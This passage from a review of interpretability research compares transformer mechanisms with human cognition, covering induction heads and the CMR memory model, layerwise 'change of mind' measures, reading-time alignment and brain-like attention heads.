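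Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied a task that does create a conflict. A text refers to a technician as "he", adds a sentence about a customer who is "she", and then leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. Repeating the latest pronoun gives the wrong answer. The researchers found that a few concept-copying heads retrieved the pronoun tied to the occupation, while many token-copying heads repeated the latest pronoun. Removing the token-copying heads raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in a Qwen model and 40 in a Llama model.

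The routes can therefore compete, whereas Feucht and colleagues had described them as independent. Competition brings the models closer to the reading theory, in which the two routes produce different pronunciations of "pint". However, the concept route carried stereotypes about occupations, so it could also supply a wrong pronoun.

Evidence from training supports the separation between token copying and concept copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying. On 34 tasks whose answers the model had to produce rather than copy, its average accuracy was 19.5%,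 compared with 20.6% for the normal model, and it still developed concept heads. So concept copying doesn't seem to need strong token copying first. The evidence on translation is weak, though, because the two models got only 6.1% and 4.3% right.

### Induction heads and human recall

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a theory of memory describes a mechanism that researchers had already found. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one.

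The context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model explains this with a context vector $t$ that changes gradually as each word arrives:

$$t_i = \rho\,t_{i-1} + \beta\,t_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $t_i^{\text{IN}}$ is the context that word $i$ brings to mind, $\beta$ controls how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the vector's length at 1. Suppose the list is "cat, lamp, river", $\beta$ is 0.7 and the words are unrelated. Then $\rho$ is about 0.71, and after "river" the context contains 0.70 of "river", 0.50 of "lamp" and 0.36 of "cat". Neighbouring words therefore have similar contexts.

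Two matrices store the associations between each word $f_i$ and the context just before it:

$$M^{FT} \leftarrow M^{FT} + t_{i-1}f_i^{\top}, \qquad M^{TF} \leftarrow M^{TF} + f_i t_{i-1}^{\top}$$

Retrieval works in two directions, from a word to its context and from a context to its words. For example, remembering "lamp" can bring back its context, which then acts as a cue for the words around it.

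Ji-An and colleagues showed that these equations resemble a two-layer transformer with one version of the induction circuit. In that version, an earlier head retrieves the position where the current token appeared before, much as $M^{FT}$ retrieves a context. A later head then uses that position to find the token that came next, and this step corresponds to $M^{TF}$.

To measure the resemblance, they averaged each head's attention scores by lag, the distance from the earlier occurrence of the current token. They then adjusted four CMR parameters to fit the resulting curve. For the strongest induction heads in 12 models, the mean squared error was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with about 1.0 for a Gaussian curve with the same number of parameters.

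A better alternative to compare with CMR would have been a single spike in attention at the next token, which the definition of an induction head implies. CMR can also produce that spike. When $\beta$ is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and CMR recalls the list in perfect order. A head could therefore fit CMR closely without resembling human memory. The fitted values of $\beta$ are more informative, and Ji-An and colleagues found that they were in a similar range to the values fitted to people.

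Ji-An and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads that fit CMR best. They measured the benefit of a longer context by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with that at the 50th. In most models, removing these heads reduced the benefit more than removing random heads did. But heads that fit CMR well also tend to be strong induction heads, so the loss of ordinary copying could explain the damage. Şahin and colleagues found that the difference in error between the two positions mostly reflects copying. Ji-An and colleagues accept that their ablation can't show that the memory-like features of these heads matter.

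### A failed prediction about neighbouring words

CMR predicts that, if models remember lists as people do, a repeated word should raise the probability of the words on both sides of its earlier occurrence, whereas ordinary induction predicts a rise only for the word that followed it.

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 words in random order, then repeated one from the middle. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffled lists to cancel out the words' meanings. People recalling a list favour the word after the one they just recalled, then the word before it, then words two places away. Most of the models' probabilities peaked sharply at the word after the repeated one, with little sign of the other preferences. The base version of Mistral favoured the repeated word itself, and Llama's probabilities were nearly flat. On this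 test, induction predicted the results better than human memory did.

This doesn't contradict the fits to attention, because Ji-An and colleagues fitted the scores before the softmax. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so scores that follow a human-like curve can still produce attention concentrated on one word. For example, if the next word's score is 3 points higher than the previous word's, it gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times as much attention.

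Bajaj and colleagues also had models reproduce 14-letter lists in order. Removing 50 induction heads from the instruction-tuned Llama lowered its probability of moving to the correct next letter from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing random heads lowered it to 0.90. The results varied widely, however. With 100 heads removed, the probability was 0.12 for induction heads and 0.21 for random heads, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing random heads did more damage than removing induction heads. The experiment supports a role for induction heads in ordered copying, which researchers would have expected even without CMR.

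The comparison leaves out the central process in CMR, a context that changes with each word. A transformer receives position information directly and processes the whole list in parallel. When memory is noisy, recalling neighbouring words helps a person who has missed the next one. This pattern is less useful to a transformer, which can attend to the exact tokens in its prompt.

### Changes of mind between layers

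Dual-process theories of thinking, which are separate from the dual-route theory of reading, hold that people often have a quick intuitive answer before a considered one. Someone asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) looked for a similar change across the layers of 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters.

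They used the logit lens to calculate the log-odds of the correct answer over the intuitive one at each layer, $\Delta_\ell$. If $m$ is the lowest value at any layer and $L$ is the last layer, their "change of mind" score is

$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } m \ge 0\\ \min(0, \Delta_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0\end{cases}$$

For example, if the log-odds are −1, −3, 0.5 and 2 over four layers, the score is 3. A second measure, time to decision, is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, which is the third layer in this example.

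Both scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer. On questions about capitals, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model ranked the tempting city higher at first and the correct one higher later. GPT-2 ranked the wrong city higher throughout, and the largest Llama did the same with the correct city. But the change-of-mind score did not show the expected difference for syllogisms or for questions about gender stereotypes. The syllogism result is a particular problem for the prediction because syllogisms are a standard test case for dual-process theories.

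Hu and colleagues then compared the models with people. They recorded how 56 people typed the names of capitals, and used existing data on tasks such as using a mouse to classify a whale as a fish or a mammal. They first predicted people's accuracy and response times from each model's final layer, then added measures of how the model's output had changed between layers. Many of these added measures improved the predictions of human behavior, although many combinations of model and human measures were almost unrelated. Larger models weren't always better at predicting human behavior.

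Such a correlation doesn't show that people and models go through the same stages. People may take longer to recall obscure capitals because they have rarely heard of them, and a model may need more layers because its training text rarely mentions them. The two measures would then rise together even if the processes had nothing in common. Controlling for the final layer's confidence removes the effect of obscurity only to the extent that confidence reflects it.

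A change in the leading answer doesn't require two stages either. In the earlier Colosseum example, heads working independently could change the leading answer from Rome to Italy. Psychology also isn't needed to predict that models settle on answers to hard questions in later layers, since machine-learning researchers had already found that image classifiers settle on an answer in earlier layers for easy pictures. The comparison also drops the idea of a separate, effortful process that can override intuition. Hu and colleagues say that they aren't matching particular moments in human thought to particular layers.

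### Reading times and layers

Research on reading comes closer to that match. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki et al., 2025) found that predictions from early layers best matched how long people first look at a word. Later layers better matched slower signals, such as the N400, a change in brain voltage about 400 ms after a word appears. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland et al., 2026) found partial support for this pattern in five languages. Early-layer activations predicted the first looks at a word better than surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is according to a model, but surprisal better predicted total reading time.

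The assumption that earlier layers correspond to earlier moments in reading evidently doesn't hold for all kinds of text. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) cites a follow-up by Kuribayashi's group that found the opposite alignment in grammatically difficult passages. The assumption is an example of what Shah and colleagues call a "linking hypothesis", which connects a measure of a model with a measure of people.

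Riccio and Maturo tested a narrower claim, that people read a word more slowly if the model's prediction of it settles in later layers. Their measure works much like the expected layer in the BERT study:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

where $s_i$ is the word's surprisal at layer $i$ and $v_i$ is the depth of that step, from 0 to 1. Across 81,957 words and ten models, words with a higher $D$ took longer to read than equally surprising words with a lower one. The gain in prediction was 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word, which makes each reading time about 0.026% more likely. It also varied between collections of text, and the average across collections was not reliably above zero.

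They also shuffled the layers before calculating $D$. The real order did better than the shuffled one in seven of eight collections, so layer order does contain a little information about reading. But *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) found that an internal quantity in Mamba, which isn't a transformer, also predicts reading times beyond the standard measures. Predicting reading times therefore doesn't show that transformer layers in particular correspond to human stages.

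### Brain-like heads and task performance

A component's outputs can resemble human brain signals even when the component contributes little to solving the task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* using sequences such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They scored every attention head in 17 models on how closely its outputs resembled people's EEG signals on the same task, and on how much it contributed to the right answer. The average correlation between the two scores was 0.017.

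They then removed heads in order of each score. Removing the most brain-like heads lowered accuracy by up to 12.8 percentage points more than removing random heads. For the heads that contributed most to the answer, the gap reached 42.6 points, with about half as many removals.

The EEG measure was coarse because it compared only eight types of sequence, and noise may have weakened the correlation. But a second result used eye tracking, so EEG noise can't explain it. One group of heads attended to the item that stood out, such as the lone B in AAABAAA, and their attention changed from sequence to sequence much as people's gaze did. On average, removing those heads did less damage than removing the same number at random.
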